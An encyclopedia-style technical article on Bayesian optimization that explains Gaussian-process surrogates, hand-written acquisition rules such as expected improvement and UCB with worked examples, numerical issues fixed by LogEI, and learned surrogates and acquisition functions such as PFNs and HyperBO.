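# Learned Acquisition Functions in Bayesian Optimization

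## How Bayesian optimization chooses the next experiment

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the input that maximizes a function when each evaluation is slow or expensive. The function is a black box, so an experimenter can choose an input and observe the output but has no formula or gradients to work with. One evaluation might consist of making an alloy at a chosen temperature and measuring its strength, or training a neural network with a chosen learning rate and measuring its accuracy. A statistical model, called the surrogate model, predicts the function's value at untested inputs, and a scoring rule, called the acquisition function, uses those predictions to choose the next input. For decades researchers derived the scoring rule by hand. Since about 2017, some have instead trained a neural network on many optimization tasks to obtain the rule, or had a language model write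 it as code. These rules are called learned acquisition functions.

The method goes back to work by Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s, and it spread after Jones, Schonlau and Welch published their Efficient Global Optimization algorithm in 1998. Many machine learning researchers adopted it after *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) applied it to tuning neural networks. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) describes the typical problem as having at most about 20 input variables and a budget of a few hundred evaluations. Laboratory budgets can be much tighter. In *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) describe a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 design variables, with each round of experiments taking days to weeks and costing hundreds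 to thousands of dollars. They estimate that researchers explore less than 0.1% of the feasible designs under those conditions.

### The loop

A run begins with a handful of evaluations, because the surrogate needs some data before its predictions are useful. The experimenter can pick these first inputs at random or spread them evenly over the input space. The computer then fits the surrogate to every result so far, computes the acquisition function from the surrogate's predictions, and searches for the input with the highest score. The experimenter evaluates the black-box function at that input and adds the result to the data. The computer refits the surrogate, and the cycle repeats, usually until the budget runs out. At the end, the experimenter can report the best input evaluated, or the input with the highest predicted value even if nobody evaluated it. Yu and colleagues think the second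 option may work better when measurements are noisy.

Each round therefore contains a smaller optimization problem, which is easy because the score takes almost no computation. If the experimenter has a finite list of possible inputs (a candidate set), the computer can score every entry. For continuous inputs, Frazier takes derivatives of the score and runs a standard gradient-based optimizer.

AntBO, an antibody-design system that Yu and colleagues use as an example, follows this pattern. Its inputs are amino-acid sequences for the part of an antibody that largely determines what the antibody binds to, and its output is binding strength. There are more possible sequences than atoms in the observable universe. AntBO fits a surrogate to the sequences it has scored and maximizes an acquisition function over sequences similar to antibodies known to be manufacturable. It found strong binders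 after fewer than fifty evaluations, but the setup can use a simulator in place of laboratory tests, so this result is better evidence of the search's efficiency than of how well the antibodies would work as drugs.

### What the surrogate predicts

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A GP is specified by a mean function, often a constant, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. Common kernels give nearby inputs a high covariance, which amounts to assuming that the function is smooth.

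Once data arrive, the prediction at any untried input x is again normal, with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). For noise-free observations y at inputs X, with prior mean m and with K the matrix of covariances among the observed inputs, the formulas are:

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − m(X))

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

Measurement noise adds its variance to the diagonal of K and changes nothing else.

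An example with one observation shows how a Gaussian process (GP) prediction changes with distance from the data. Suppose the GP has a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1, and a kernel that decays as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length-scale that sets how quickly the function varies. If the one evaluation returned 1.0, the GP predicts exactly 1.0 at that input, with a standard deviation of 0. Half a length-scale away, it predicts 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Two length-scales away, it predicts 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is nearly the prior.

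The observed values y appear in the formula for the mean and are absent from the formula for the variance. With a fixed kernel, the GP's uncertainty depends on where the experimenter has looked and has nothing to do with what turned up there. (Software normally re-estimates the kernel's length-scale from the data, so the values do have an indirect influence.)

These predictions rely on the assumption, stated explicitly in *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026), that the true function is a draw from the Gaussian process that models it. A real chemical reaction may not satisfy this assumption, and a badly chosen kernel can give narrow error bars around wrong predictions.

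### Three hand-written rules

There are two reasons to evaluate an input. Exploitation means evaluating where the predicted mean is high. Exploration means evaluating where the standard deviation is high, since we learn more from a result there and it might turn out far better than expected. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) considers each strategy alone. Always choosing the highest mean is too greedy too early and tends to get stuck in a shallow local maximum. Always choosing the highest standard deviation is a good way to learn the whole function, and provably gathers at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same number of inputs could give. But it uses evaluations to reduce uncertainty everywhere, including in regions that have no chance of containing the maximum.

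The standard acquisition functions mix the two. Write b for the best value so far and z for (μ(x) − b)/σ(x), the number of standard deviations by which the prediction exceeds b. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ its density. Then probability of improvement (PI), expected improvement (EI) and upper confidence bound (UCB) are:

PI(x) = Φ(z)

EI(x) = (μ(x) − b) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z)

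UCB(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x)

Probability of improvement (PI) is the chance that an input's result beats b, the best value so far. It ignores the size of the improvement, so a nearly certain gain of 0.001 outscores a one-in-three chance of doubling the result. Yu and colleagues note that PI can exploit too much for this reason. The usual remedy is to add a threshold ξ, which changes the rule to Φ((μ(x) − b − ξ)/σ(x)), the chance of beating b by at least ξ.

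EI also accounts for the size of the improvement. Frazier derives it by assuming that one evaluation is left, measurements are noise-free, and the experimenter must report an input that the run has evaluated. Evaluating x then raises the best value by f(x) − b if f(x) is larger than b, and by nothing otherwise. EI is the average of that gain under the GP's prediction. If f(x) is written as μ + σu, with u a standard normal variable, the gain is positive when u exceeds −z, so EI is the integral of (μ − b + σu)φ(u) from −z to infinity. The μ − b term integrates to (μ − b)Φ(z) and the σu term to σφ(z), which gives the formula above. EI rises with the mean and with the standard deviation, and it is zero at inputs that the run has already evaluated. It is the most commonly used of the three, although some packages compute its logarithm instead for numerical stability.

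UCB scores each input by an optimistic estimate, and the constant β sets the amount of optimism. With β = 2, the score is roughly the 98th percentile of the predicted distribution. Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier on the standard deviation as the square root of β. Both conventions are in use, so the same value of β can mean different amounts of optimism in different papers.

*Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* points out that, under a GP, all three rules depend on the model only through the predictive mean and variance at each candidate. Some other hand-written rules need more than these two values. The knowledge gradient, for instance, measures how much one more result is expected to raise the highest predicted mean anywhere in the input space, and computing it takes simulation or a discretized input space.

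### Candidates A and B

Suppose the best value so far is 1.0 and we must choose between two candidates. The GP predicts a mean of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 for candidate A, and a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6 for candidate B. A is fairly likely to give a small gain, while B will more likely than not fall short of 1.0 but could give a much larger gain.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Rule picks |
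|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 0.84 | 0.37 | A |
| EI | 0.108 | 0.153 | B |
| UCB, β = 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.98 | A |
| UCB, β = 2 | 1.30 | 2.00 | B |

For A, z is 1 and PI is Φ(1) = 0.84. For B, z is −0.33 and PI is Φ(−0.33) = 0.37, much lower than for A. But B has the higher EI, at −0.2 × 0.369 + 0.6 × 0.377 = 0.153, compared with 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.242 = 0.108 for A. The ranking reverses because B gains about three times as much as A when it improves on the current best, though it does so less than half as often. Dividing EI by PI gives this average gain, which is about 0.13 for A and 0.41 for B.

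UCB's choice depends on β. It scores A at 1.1 + 0.1β and B at 0.8 + 0.6β, so it picks A when β is below 0.6 and B when β is above 0.6. (In the square-root convention, the switch comes at 0.36.) The sample code in Yu and colleagues' tutorial uses β = 2 by default and would pick B. PI's choice likewise depends on its threshold, and it switches from A to B if the experimenter requires an improvement of more than 0.16.

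Every row of the table used the same data and model, so the choice of experiment depended on the acquisition function and, for UCB or PI with a threshold, on a constant that the user sets. This would hardly matter with two candidates and money for two evaluations, since the experimenter could run both. But when a search reaches less than a thousandth of the possible designs, a candidate that the acquisition function passes over may never be tested. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) argues that the acquisition function matters in practice because it determines where limited experimental capacity goes.

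The right choice between A and B depends on the goal. If the next sample is the last and only has to clear a standard of 1.0, PI gives the right answer. If larger gains are worth proportionally more, EI does. If every result counts as it comes in, as with revenue from a series of advertisements, A is the better immediate choice because its mean is higher, regardless of its tail.

### Regret, and the evaluations after the next one

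To compare rules over a whole run, researchers use regret, the gap between the function's true maximum and the best value found so far. Suppose the true maximum in the example is 2.0. Regret is 1.0 before the next evaluation. If A returns its mean of 1.1, regret falls to 0.9. If B returns its mean of 0.8, regret stays at 1.0. If B returns 1.4, one standard deviation above its mean, regret falls to 0.6. This quantity is also called simple regret to distinguish it from cumulative regret, which adds up the gap between the true maximum and the value at each input evaluated during the run. Every poor experiment adds to cumulative regret, but simple regret depends only on the best value found.

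The algorithm cannot observe either kind of regret, because the true maximum is unknown. Researchers can compute regret on test functions whose maximum they know, or prove bounds on it. Srinivas and colleagues proved that if the function is a draw from the GP, and UCB's β grows slowly according to their formula, then with high probability cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of evaluations. The average regret per evaluation therefore shrinks toward zero. The best value found is at least as close to the maximum as the average value, so it converges to the maximum too. The formula leads to much more exploration than the tutorial code's default, which multiplies the standard deviation by 2. For 1,000 candidates and 90% confidence, the formula's multiplier is about 5.3 at the tenth evaluation. The theorem does not cover the default, so users who keep it are relying on practical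 experience.

Another limitation of PI, EI and UCB is that they are myopic, meaning that they score the next evaluation without accounting for what it would make possible afterwards. EI is by construction optimal when exactly one evaluation remains, but Frazier points out that it is not obviously optimal when more remain. In principle, stochastic dynamic programming gives the best rule for any budget by considering every result the next evaluation might return, the best choice after each of those results, and so on to the end of the budget. The calculation grows far too fast to carry out, and approximate versions have seen little use. Yu and colleagues argue that because the surrogate is itself an approximation, precise planning often isn't worth the computation, except perhaps when the budget allows only a very small number of trials. A fair number of laboratories have budgets that small.

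### Training the rule instead of deriving it

No hand-written rule works best on every problem. *FunBO* (Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues, 2024) reports that the performance of EI, UCB and PI varies significantly between types of function, so in practice people choose a rule by trial and error. Many users solve similar problems repeatedly, such as tuning the same machine learning model on different data sets or the same controller on slightly different machines. Meta-training takes advantage of this by training on many optimization tasks so that the result works on new tasks of the same kind. *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization* (Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2019) keeps the GP and the rest of the loop but replaces the acquisition function with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reach low regret on stand-ins for the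 real problem that are quick to evaluate, such as simulations. Besides the mean and standard deviation, the network receives the input's location, the current step number and the total budget. EI would score A and B the same wherever they lay, but the network can favor B because functions in the training set tended to peak in that region. Favoring that region can lead to poor choices on tasks unlike the training tasks (out of distribution), where Aglietti and colleagues find that learned rules often do poorly.

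Meta-training adjusts the network's weights across many tasks, and the weights then stay fixed. The network can still adapt to a new task during each run because it receives that task's data as input. This is called in-context adaptation. In Volpp and colleagues' system, the network receives the data in condensed form, through the GP's predictions. In other designs, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in the raw list of past inputs and results.

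The surrogate only predicts, and the acquisition function chooses the next experiment. A GP may give B a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, but the acquisition function determines whether to test B. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) traces each hand-written rule to a statement of what its user values, such as a better result or more knowledge of where the maximum lies, and this statement can be read from the formula. A trained network has no such formula, only weights that did well on its training tasks, so the values behind its choices can't be read the same way, even if the surrogate's predictions are unchanged. This difference matters for anyone who hopes to keep prediction separate from the pursuit of goals, as in proposals for a non-agentic scientist AI.

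## How transparent hand-written acquisition rules are

A hand-written acquisition rule can be transparent in three separate ways. It has a readable criterion if a person can tell from its definition what counts as a good experiment, predictable behaviour if that person can also foresee which experiments it will pick, and faithful software if the program finds the input that the formula ranks highest. Nearly every hand-written rule has a readable criterion. The formula for expected improvement (EI), for example, fits on one line, and anyone who knows the normal distribution can work out what it rewards. Predictable behaviour is much rarer, and the usual software for EI was unfaithful over large parts of the input space, a problem that the literature largely overlooked until 2023.

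### What the formula tells a reader

The tutorial *Thinking inside the box* (2022) interprets EI as the expected increase in the experimenter's reward from one more evaluation. This interpretation shows that EI ignores how badly an experiment might fail. If the best value so far is 1.0, results of 0.99 and −100 both count as zero improvement. A chemist whose bad batches could damage the reactor can see this before running any experiments and choose another rule.

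A rule's formula shows what it does more reliably than its name. In SMAC3, a package for tuning algorithms, "logEI" means EI for a Gaussian process (GP) fitted to the logarithm of the objective. In the packages BoTorch and Optuna, it means the logarithm of EI. *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) warns that these are very different functions. Taking the logarithm of EI doesn't change how it ranks inputs, but fitting the GP to the logarithm of the objective changes the predictions and can change the ranking.

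### How the surrogate's prior changes the choice

Specialists held opposite views of how EI behaves, though all of them could read its formula. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* says that EI is widely known to be too greedy. Many researchers working on problems with dozens or hundreds of input variables believed instead that EI explores too much, wasting evaluations on highly uncertain inputs along the edges of the search space. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, traced this behaviour to the GP surrogate, mainly to its assumed length-scales.

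In a problem with 24 input variables, each running from 0 to 1, two random points are typically about 2.0 apart. With a length-scale of 0.5, that distance is four length-scales, and the squared-exponential kernel from the earlier example gives a correlation of exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so each observation carries almost no information about the rest of the space. Hvarfner and colleagues calculated that even 5,000 evenly spread observations would be effectively independent under such a model.

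Nearly every untried input now has the same prediction, the prior mean with the full prior standard deviation. One might expect EI to send the next experiment somewhere unexplored. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that it does the opposite. If observations are independent and the best value b exceeds the prior mean c, the input with the highest EI has a correlation ρ with the best input so far that satisfies

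ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (b − c)/σ_f

where σ_f is the prior standard deviation. If b lies one prior standard deviation above the mean, ρ must be at least 0.54, so the next experiment falls within about 1.1 length-scales of the best one. At two standard deviations, ρ must be at least 0.75. Near the best input the predicted mean rises toward b, and this raises EI by more than the lost uncertainty lowers it. The run becomes a local search around the current best, and the paper found this behaviour with common settings in as few as six dimensions. EI can still pick points on the boundary, but for another reason: if fitting produces a very long length-scale along some variable, the model treats that variable as irrelevant, so an extreme value costs nothing.

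The paper's remedy changes the prior so that the expected length-scale grows with the square root of the number of variables, and keeps the same acquisition function. The most probable length-scale is then about 0.5 for 6 variables and 1.0 for 24, which raises the correlation between typical points in the example from 0.0003 to 0.14. The remedy also holds the prior variance constant, since it otherwise tends to shrink during a run. On five tasks with 6 to 32 variables, the new settings did at least as well as a common older prior, and substantially better on four.

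BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta, adopted the new prior in version 0.12.0. Its earlier default favoured a length-scale of about 0.33 regardless of the number of variables. A user who relied on the defaults could therefore get a different recommendation after upgrading, even with the same data and the same EI formula. In *BO-Arena*, a benchmark for problems with many variables, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found that plain EI with the old defaults performed far worse than the 2024 method.

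### Where the software for EI departed from the formula

EI equals σ(x)h(z), where h(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z) and z is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted mean exceeds the best value so far. z is usually near zero for candidates worth testing, but it is a large negative number in most of the input space, where points are much worse than the best value found. The value of h is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at z = −5 and about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ at z = −10. At z = −40, φ is about 10⁻³⁴⁸, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent, so the computer stores zero.

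These tiny values matter because software usually searches for the highest score by starting from several inputs, computing the gradient of the score at each, and moving uphill. The slope of h is Φ(z), which drops below 10⁻¹⁰ at about z = −6.4. An optimizer that starts there has almost no gradient to follow, so it stays where it is. If every starting point is like this, the program returns one of its random starting points, though the log would still record it as EI's choice.

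In *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Ament, Daulton and colleagues counted the inputs at which the gradient of EI fell below 10⁻¹⁰ on the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local bumps around one narrow peak. The share grew with the number of observations and the number of dimensions. The problem can occur even when the surrogate is good. In one of their examples, the GP had 60 observations and sensible predictions, yet most test inputs had predicted means many standard deviations below the best value. According to their theorem, the problem is worst when the function's high values occupy a small part of the space and the run has already come close to the maximum. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also reports that more inputs have the same EI value as the dimension grows. Even on an easy problem,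 a smooth ten-dimensional bowl with a single optimum, Ament and colleagues found that EI's progress stalled after about 75 evaluations.

Their repair, LogEI, computes the logarithm of EI without computing EI first:

LogEI(x) = log σ(x) + log h(z)

log h(z) = −z²/2 − ½ log(2π) + log(1 + zΦ(z)/φ(z))

The ratio Φ(z)/φ(z) has an ordinary size even when both parts are tiny, and numerical libraries can compute it directly. For extremely negative z, where the last term loses accuracy, the code substitutes −2 log|z|. At z = −40, log h is about −808 and its slope is about 40, which is steep enough for the optimizer to follow. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, LogEI has the same best input as EI wherever EI is positive, so the change makes the computation more accurate without changing the criterion.

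On the Ackley test function, LogEI found much better values than EI, and the gap widened with dimension. The gains were smaller on the Michalewicz function. Ament and colleagues also compared a version of LogEI for constrained problems with published results from a genetic algorithm. On a pressure-vessel design problem, where lower scores are better, the worst of 16 LogEI runs reached 5,659 after 110 evaluations, while the best of the genetic algorithm's 30 runs reached 6,060 with 80,000 evaluations. On a welded-beam problem, LogEI did slightly worse, at 1.750 against 1.728, again with far fewer evaluations.

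Differences were insignificant on a 103-dimensional model-tuning problem and a 100-dimensional route-planning problem. If the surrogate predicts badly, finding its highest-scoring input more accurately doesn't help much. Most of the comparisons started each search from 16 random inputs, although the bowl experiment used BoTorch's default, which favours promising starting points. That default improved the results in the paper's own tests, so the advantage over a carefully configured EI is probably smaller than the main figures suggest. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) adds that LogEI both stabilizes the arithmetic and reshapes the gradients even where plain EI is computable, so either change could explain the improvement.

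Ament and colleagues recommend LogEI regardless. They argue that if plain EI ever performs better, the likely cause is accidental exploration from its failed searches, and that users who want random exploration should add it explicitly.

### The search inside each step

Even with LogEI, the acquisition function is not easy to maximize, because it usually has many local peaks and a gradient search can stop on a low one. The standard remedy, as Doumont and colleagues describe it, is to score a large set of inputs, keep the best few, and run a gradient search from each. The default settings of five published methods range from 512 to 5,000 scored inputs and from zero to ten gradient searches.

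Packages also differ in where they start optimizing the acquisition function. According to Ament and colleagues, Spearmint perturbs the best input so far, GPyOpt adds the best observed inputs to random ones, Trieste keeps the top-scoring inputs from a random set, and BoTorch draws from such a set with probabilities that favour high scores. Sources disagree about scikit-optimize. Ament and colleagues list it as restarting from uniformly random points, while *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lists it as choosing its starting points in an informed way.

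Doumont and colleagues give an example of how code can differ from the method it is meant to reproduce. GIT-BO, a 2026 method by Yu, Picard and Ahmed, came with public code for a baseline meant to reproduce the method of Hvarfner and colleagues. The code scored 3 inputs and refined 1, where the original scored 1,024 and refined 4. It used EI instead of LogEI. It also appeared to rescale the results before fitting the GP but leave the best value so far in its original units. If the results ran from 0 to 50, the GP would be fitted to values between 0 and 1 while EI measured improvement over 50, so the score would be effectively zero everywhere. Yu, the first author, told Doumont and colleagues that the paper's experiments did not use plain EI or contain the units error, and was still investigating why the public code differed. It remains unclear which code produced the published comparison.

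These settings do not always matter. When Doumont and colleagues switched off a popular trick for sampling near the current best input, the 2024 method performed just as well on the problems they tried. The same trick mattered a lot for TuRBO, an older method that has no gradient search to refine its candidates. A user can't tell from the acquisition function whether such a setting will matter. Geminiani and Klein (2026), in *IQS-BO*, cite the sampling, restarts and numerical optimization needed in every round as a reason to have a trained network make the choice.

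### Entropy search and lookahead

Some hand-written rules have criteria that are easy to state and very hard to compute. Entropy search values an experiment by how much its result should reduce uncertainty about the location x* of the maximum. With D for the data so far and H for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the score is:

ES(x) = H[p(x* | D)] − E_y H[p(x* | D, (x, y))]

The expectation is over the GP's predictive distribution for the result y at x. This criterion can justify an experiment that has no chance of setting a new record. For example, a short training run of a neural network can show which settings would do best in a long one.

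No closed formula exists for the entropy of a GP's maximizer x*, so researchers have looked for versions of entropy search that are easier to approximate. *α-PFN* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. Predictive entropy search uses the symmetry of mutual information to measure how much knowing x* would reduce uncertainty about the result y. Max-value entropy search does the same for the maximum value f*, and joint entropy search for x* and f* together. All three average over sampled guesses about the maximum. To obtain a guess at x*, the software draws an approximate function from the GP and maximizes it, which adds another numerical search. Max-value entropy search treats the prediction as a normal distribution cut off at f*, an approximation that holds only when measurements are free of noise. Rakotoarison and colleagues train a network to replace these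 approximations.

Candidates A and B from the earlier example show how hard the choice is to foresee. A has a predicted mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and B has 0.8 and 0.6. For one sampled value of f*, the max-value score depends only on (f* − μ)/σ, and the candidate with the smaller value scores higher. A scores higher if the sampled maximum is below 1.16, and B does if it is above. The software averages over several samples, so the choice depends on the random draws. Ament and colleagues included joint entropy search in their tests. It did slightly better than LogEI on Ackley, failed on Michalewicz "for some reason", and took almost a hundred times as long to compute.

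Lookahead rules address the short-sightedness of EI by counting later evaluations. With two evaluations left and noise-free measurements, the score is:

V(x) = EI(x) + E_y [max over x′ of EI(x′ | D, (x, y))]

The second term is the improvement expected from the best follow-up experiment, averaged over the possible results of the first. Each possible result requires its own search for the best x′. With 1,000 candidates and ten possible results per experiment, scoring every candidate takes about 10⁷ EI computations for two steps and 10¹¹ for three. The choice also depends on the remaining budget, so the same data can lead to one experiment with two evaluations left and another with ten. The formula defines the rule's objective exactly, but a person has little hope of working out its choices by hand.

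### What a written criterion makes possible

A formula still gives researchers something to prove theorems about. The guarantee of Srinivas and colleagues for upper confidence bound (UCB) is the best-known case. With their √β as the multiplier, they bound the cumulative regret after T evaluations by:

R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T)

C depends only on the noise level, and γ_T is the most information that any T evaluations could provide about the function under the GP. The proof first sets β large enough that, with high probability, the true function stays within √β standard deviations of the predicted mean at every input and every step. UCB picks the input with the highest upper limit, which is at least as high as the true maximum, so the regret of the chosen input is at most the width of its interval, 2√β σ(x). Each evaluation at an input with a wide interval yields information, and γ_T caps the total,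 so the intervals at the chosen inputs can't stay wide.

Besides a function drawn from the GP and the prescribed schedule for β, the basic theorem requires the correct kernel, normal noise with a known variance, and the exact maximizer in every round. Typical practice breaks all of these assumptions, since software estimates the length-scales from the data and searches for the maximizer approximately. Users mostly set β by convention. The default multiplier is 1.96 in scikit-optimize and 2.576 in the bayesian-optimization package, the values for 95% and 99% intervals. Srinivas and colleagues themselves divided β by 5 in their experiments because it worked better, which lowers the multiplier in the earlier 1,000-candidate example from 5.3 to about 2.4.

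The bound can also be uninformative when every assumption holds. If observations are nearly independent, as in the 24-variable example, γ_T grows in proportion to T, and the bound on average regret is 2√β prior standard deviations. When the multiplier √β is above 5, the bound exceeds ten prior standard deviations, and random guessing would almost certainly stay below it. Anyone can discover this by checking the assumptions against their problem.

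Auditors can also check code against a formula. Ament and colleagues found that HEBO, another optimization package, switched at z = −6 to an approximation of log EI that omitted a constant from the normal density. The error reached more than 1.02 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2.8, and the score jumped at the switch. They could call this a mistake because the exact formula has no jump there.

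Finally, people can change a hand-written criterion for a stated reason and know what the change means. If a candidate may violate a safety limit, the usual modification multiplies its EI by the probability that it satisfies the limit. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. A's score falls from 0.108 to 0.097 and B's from 0.153 to 0.077, so the choice switches from B to A, and the experimenter can trace the switch to B's lower probability of satisfying the limit.

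*Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* proves that EI is far from optimal for identifying the best of a finite list of options, because it spends too many evaluations on the option that currently looks best. The paper therefore adds a randomized step that sometimes evaluates the strongest alternative instead, and proves that the new rule, suitably tuned, is asymptotically optimal for this task when measurement noise is normal.

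## Learning the model versus learning the choice

A Bayesian optimization loop turns data into predictions, predictions into scores, and scores into the next experiment. Researchers have placed trained networks at different points in this chain, which gives four arrangements:

- Learned surrogate: training produces the model that predicts the black-box function, and a hand-written rule such as expected improvement (EI) turns its predictions into a choice.
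- Learned approximation of a rule: a person defines the score with a formula, and a network estimates the score because the exact calculation is too slow.
- Learned rule: a conventional surrogate, usually a Gaussian process (GP), makes the predictions, and a network turns them into scores that no formula defines.
- Learned policy without a surrogate: a single network goes from the raw data to the next input, or to a score for each candidate, with no separate model in between.

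### Learned surrogates

Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023), in *PFNs4BO*, replaced the GP with a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a transformer trained entirely on synthetic data. A program draws a random function from a prior, such as a GP with random length-scales. It evaluates the function at random inputs, hides one of the results, and gives the network the rest. The network outputs a probability distribution for the hidden result, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

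loss = E[−log q(y | x, D)]

D is the visible data, x is the input with the hidden result y, and q is the network's output. The program repeats this with millions of new functions.

Many functions could have produced the same visible data, so the loss is lowest when the network weights each possible answer by how often it occurs with those data in training. Suppose half the functions in the prior are smooth and half are jagged, and the smooth ones produce data like these three times as often. Three quarters of the training examples with such data then come from smooth functions, so the best output gives 75% of the weight to predictions based on smooth functions, which is the same weight Bayes' rule gives. On a real task, the trained network takes the results so far and a candidate as input and returns a prediction in one forward pass.

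The prior can be anything that a program can sample from. Müller and colleagues trained versions on GPs and on random neural networks. They also trained one on data sets in which 30% of the input variables had no effect, an assumption that is hard to build into an ordinary GP.

The network's output is a histogram over possible results, so computing EI from it takes only a sum. With b as the best value so far, a bin from l to u with probability p contributes:

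- p × ((l + u)/2 − b) if the whole bin lies above b
- p × (u − b)² / (2(u − l)) if b falls inside the bin
- nothing if the whole bin lies below b

Candidate B from the earlier example has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and b = 1.0. With bins half a unit wide, the probabilities are about 0.248 for results from 1.0 to 1.5, 0.099 for 1.5 to 2.0, and 0.021 for 2.0 to 2.5. The average gains in those bins are 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, so the bins contribute 0.162, and the tail above 2.5 adds 0.004. The expected improvement is therefore 0.166, compared with 0.153 from the normal formula, and narrower bins shrink the difference. Probability of improvement is the sum of the probabilities above b, or 0.37.

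A PFN trained on a GP prior should behave like that GP, and mostly does. Müller and colleagues ran both with the same prior on 3,000 artificial tasks. After 50 evaluations, the two had tied on 1,917 tasks, the PFN had won 564, and the GP had won 519. About 100,000 synthetic data sets were too few to train the PFN to reproduce the GP's predictions, but about 20 million were enough. PFNs also tend to do worse on data that is very unlikely under their prior, which Müller and colleagues consider a smaller problem for GPs.

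TabPFN is a PFN for general tables of data and was not trained on optimization problems. In *Zero-Shot Bayesian Optimization with TabPFN*, Rogers and Ponnada (2026) used version 2 as a surrogate without further training. At each step their program scores 5,000 candidates in one forward pass and applies a hand-written rule, by default upper confidence bound (UCB) with a multiplier of 1. TabPFN's 95% prediction intervals contained the true value 94% of the time on one benchmark and 95% on another. EI, its logarithm and UCB gave statistically equivalent final results, within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the main benchmark. Rogers and Ponnada conclude that the choice of acquisition function makes no meaningful difference when the surrogate's uncertainty is accurate.

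That conclusion seems too broad. In the same paper, an ordinary GP scored about 0.027 lower with UCB at a multiplier of 0.1 than with EI, so a poorly set rule still hurts performance. TabPFN also has limits as a surrogate. *GIT-BO* (2025) uses it for problems with many variables, but TabPFN can process at most 10,000 points at once, counting data and candidates. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) tested it inside evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of solutions by mutation and selection. The paper found specific failure modes and advises against treating TabPFN as a universal replacement for conventional surrogates.

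Other learned surrogates keep the GP and learn its prior from real past tasks. *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) introduced HyperBO, which does this before the new task begins. If the past tasks share the same inputs, HyperBO computes the mean and covariance of the results across tasks and adjusts the GP's mean function and kernel to match them. If the inputs differ between tasks, it maximizes the likelihood of the past results instead. An ordinary acquisition function then uses the trained GP. Wang and colleagues prove regret bounds assuming that the past functions and the new one are independent draws from the same unknown GP. This assumption may fail when a laboratory moves to a new kind of material.

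*Few-Shot Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel Surrogates* (Wistuba and Grabocka, 2021) presents FSBO, a method that learns the kernel. A neural network φ transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them, so the covariance is k(φ(x), φ(x′)). Training this deep kernel maximizes the likelihood of the results across past tasks. In one example, the past tasks are sine waves with random heights and phases. The average of these waves is zero everywhere, so it gives no information about where a new wave peaks. The trained kernel captures how values at different inputs vary together, and with it the optimizer found a maximum of a new wave within three steps.

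FSBO trains its surrogate to predict and uses EI in every experiment. But it chooses its starting points with an evolutionary search for the set that gives the lowest regret on past tasks.

### Learned approximations of a rule

The α-PFN of Rakotoarison and colleagues replaces the slow sampling in entropy search with two stages of training.

First, a program generates functions from a GP prior in an approximate form that makes it easy to find each function's maximum. A base PFN then learns to predict results as usual, except that the input sometimes includes the location of the maximum, its value, or both. Comparing its predictions with and without this extra information I gives the information gain for one function:

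gain = H[q(y | x, D)] − H[q(y | x, D, I)]

The entropy H is easy to compute from a histogram. In the second stage, another PFN learns to predict this gain from D and x alone. Suppose that, given the data, the maximum is at one of two places, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. For some candidate, learning that the maximum is at the first place would give a gain of 0.1, and learning that it is at the second would give 0.5. The training data contain these gains in the same proportions, so the mean of the trained network's output should be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, which is the candidate's entropy search score. Rakotoarison and colleagues prove the general result assuming that the base PFN's predictions are exact, so any errors in those predictions carry over into the scores.

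Rakotoarison and colleagues also trained both networks on artificial data sets whose inputs cluster as they do in real runs, where evaluations concentrate around promising inputs. They did this because networks trained on evenly spread inputs appeared to do worse on problems with more variables.

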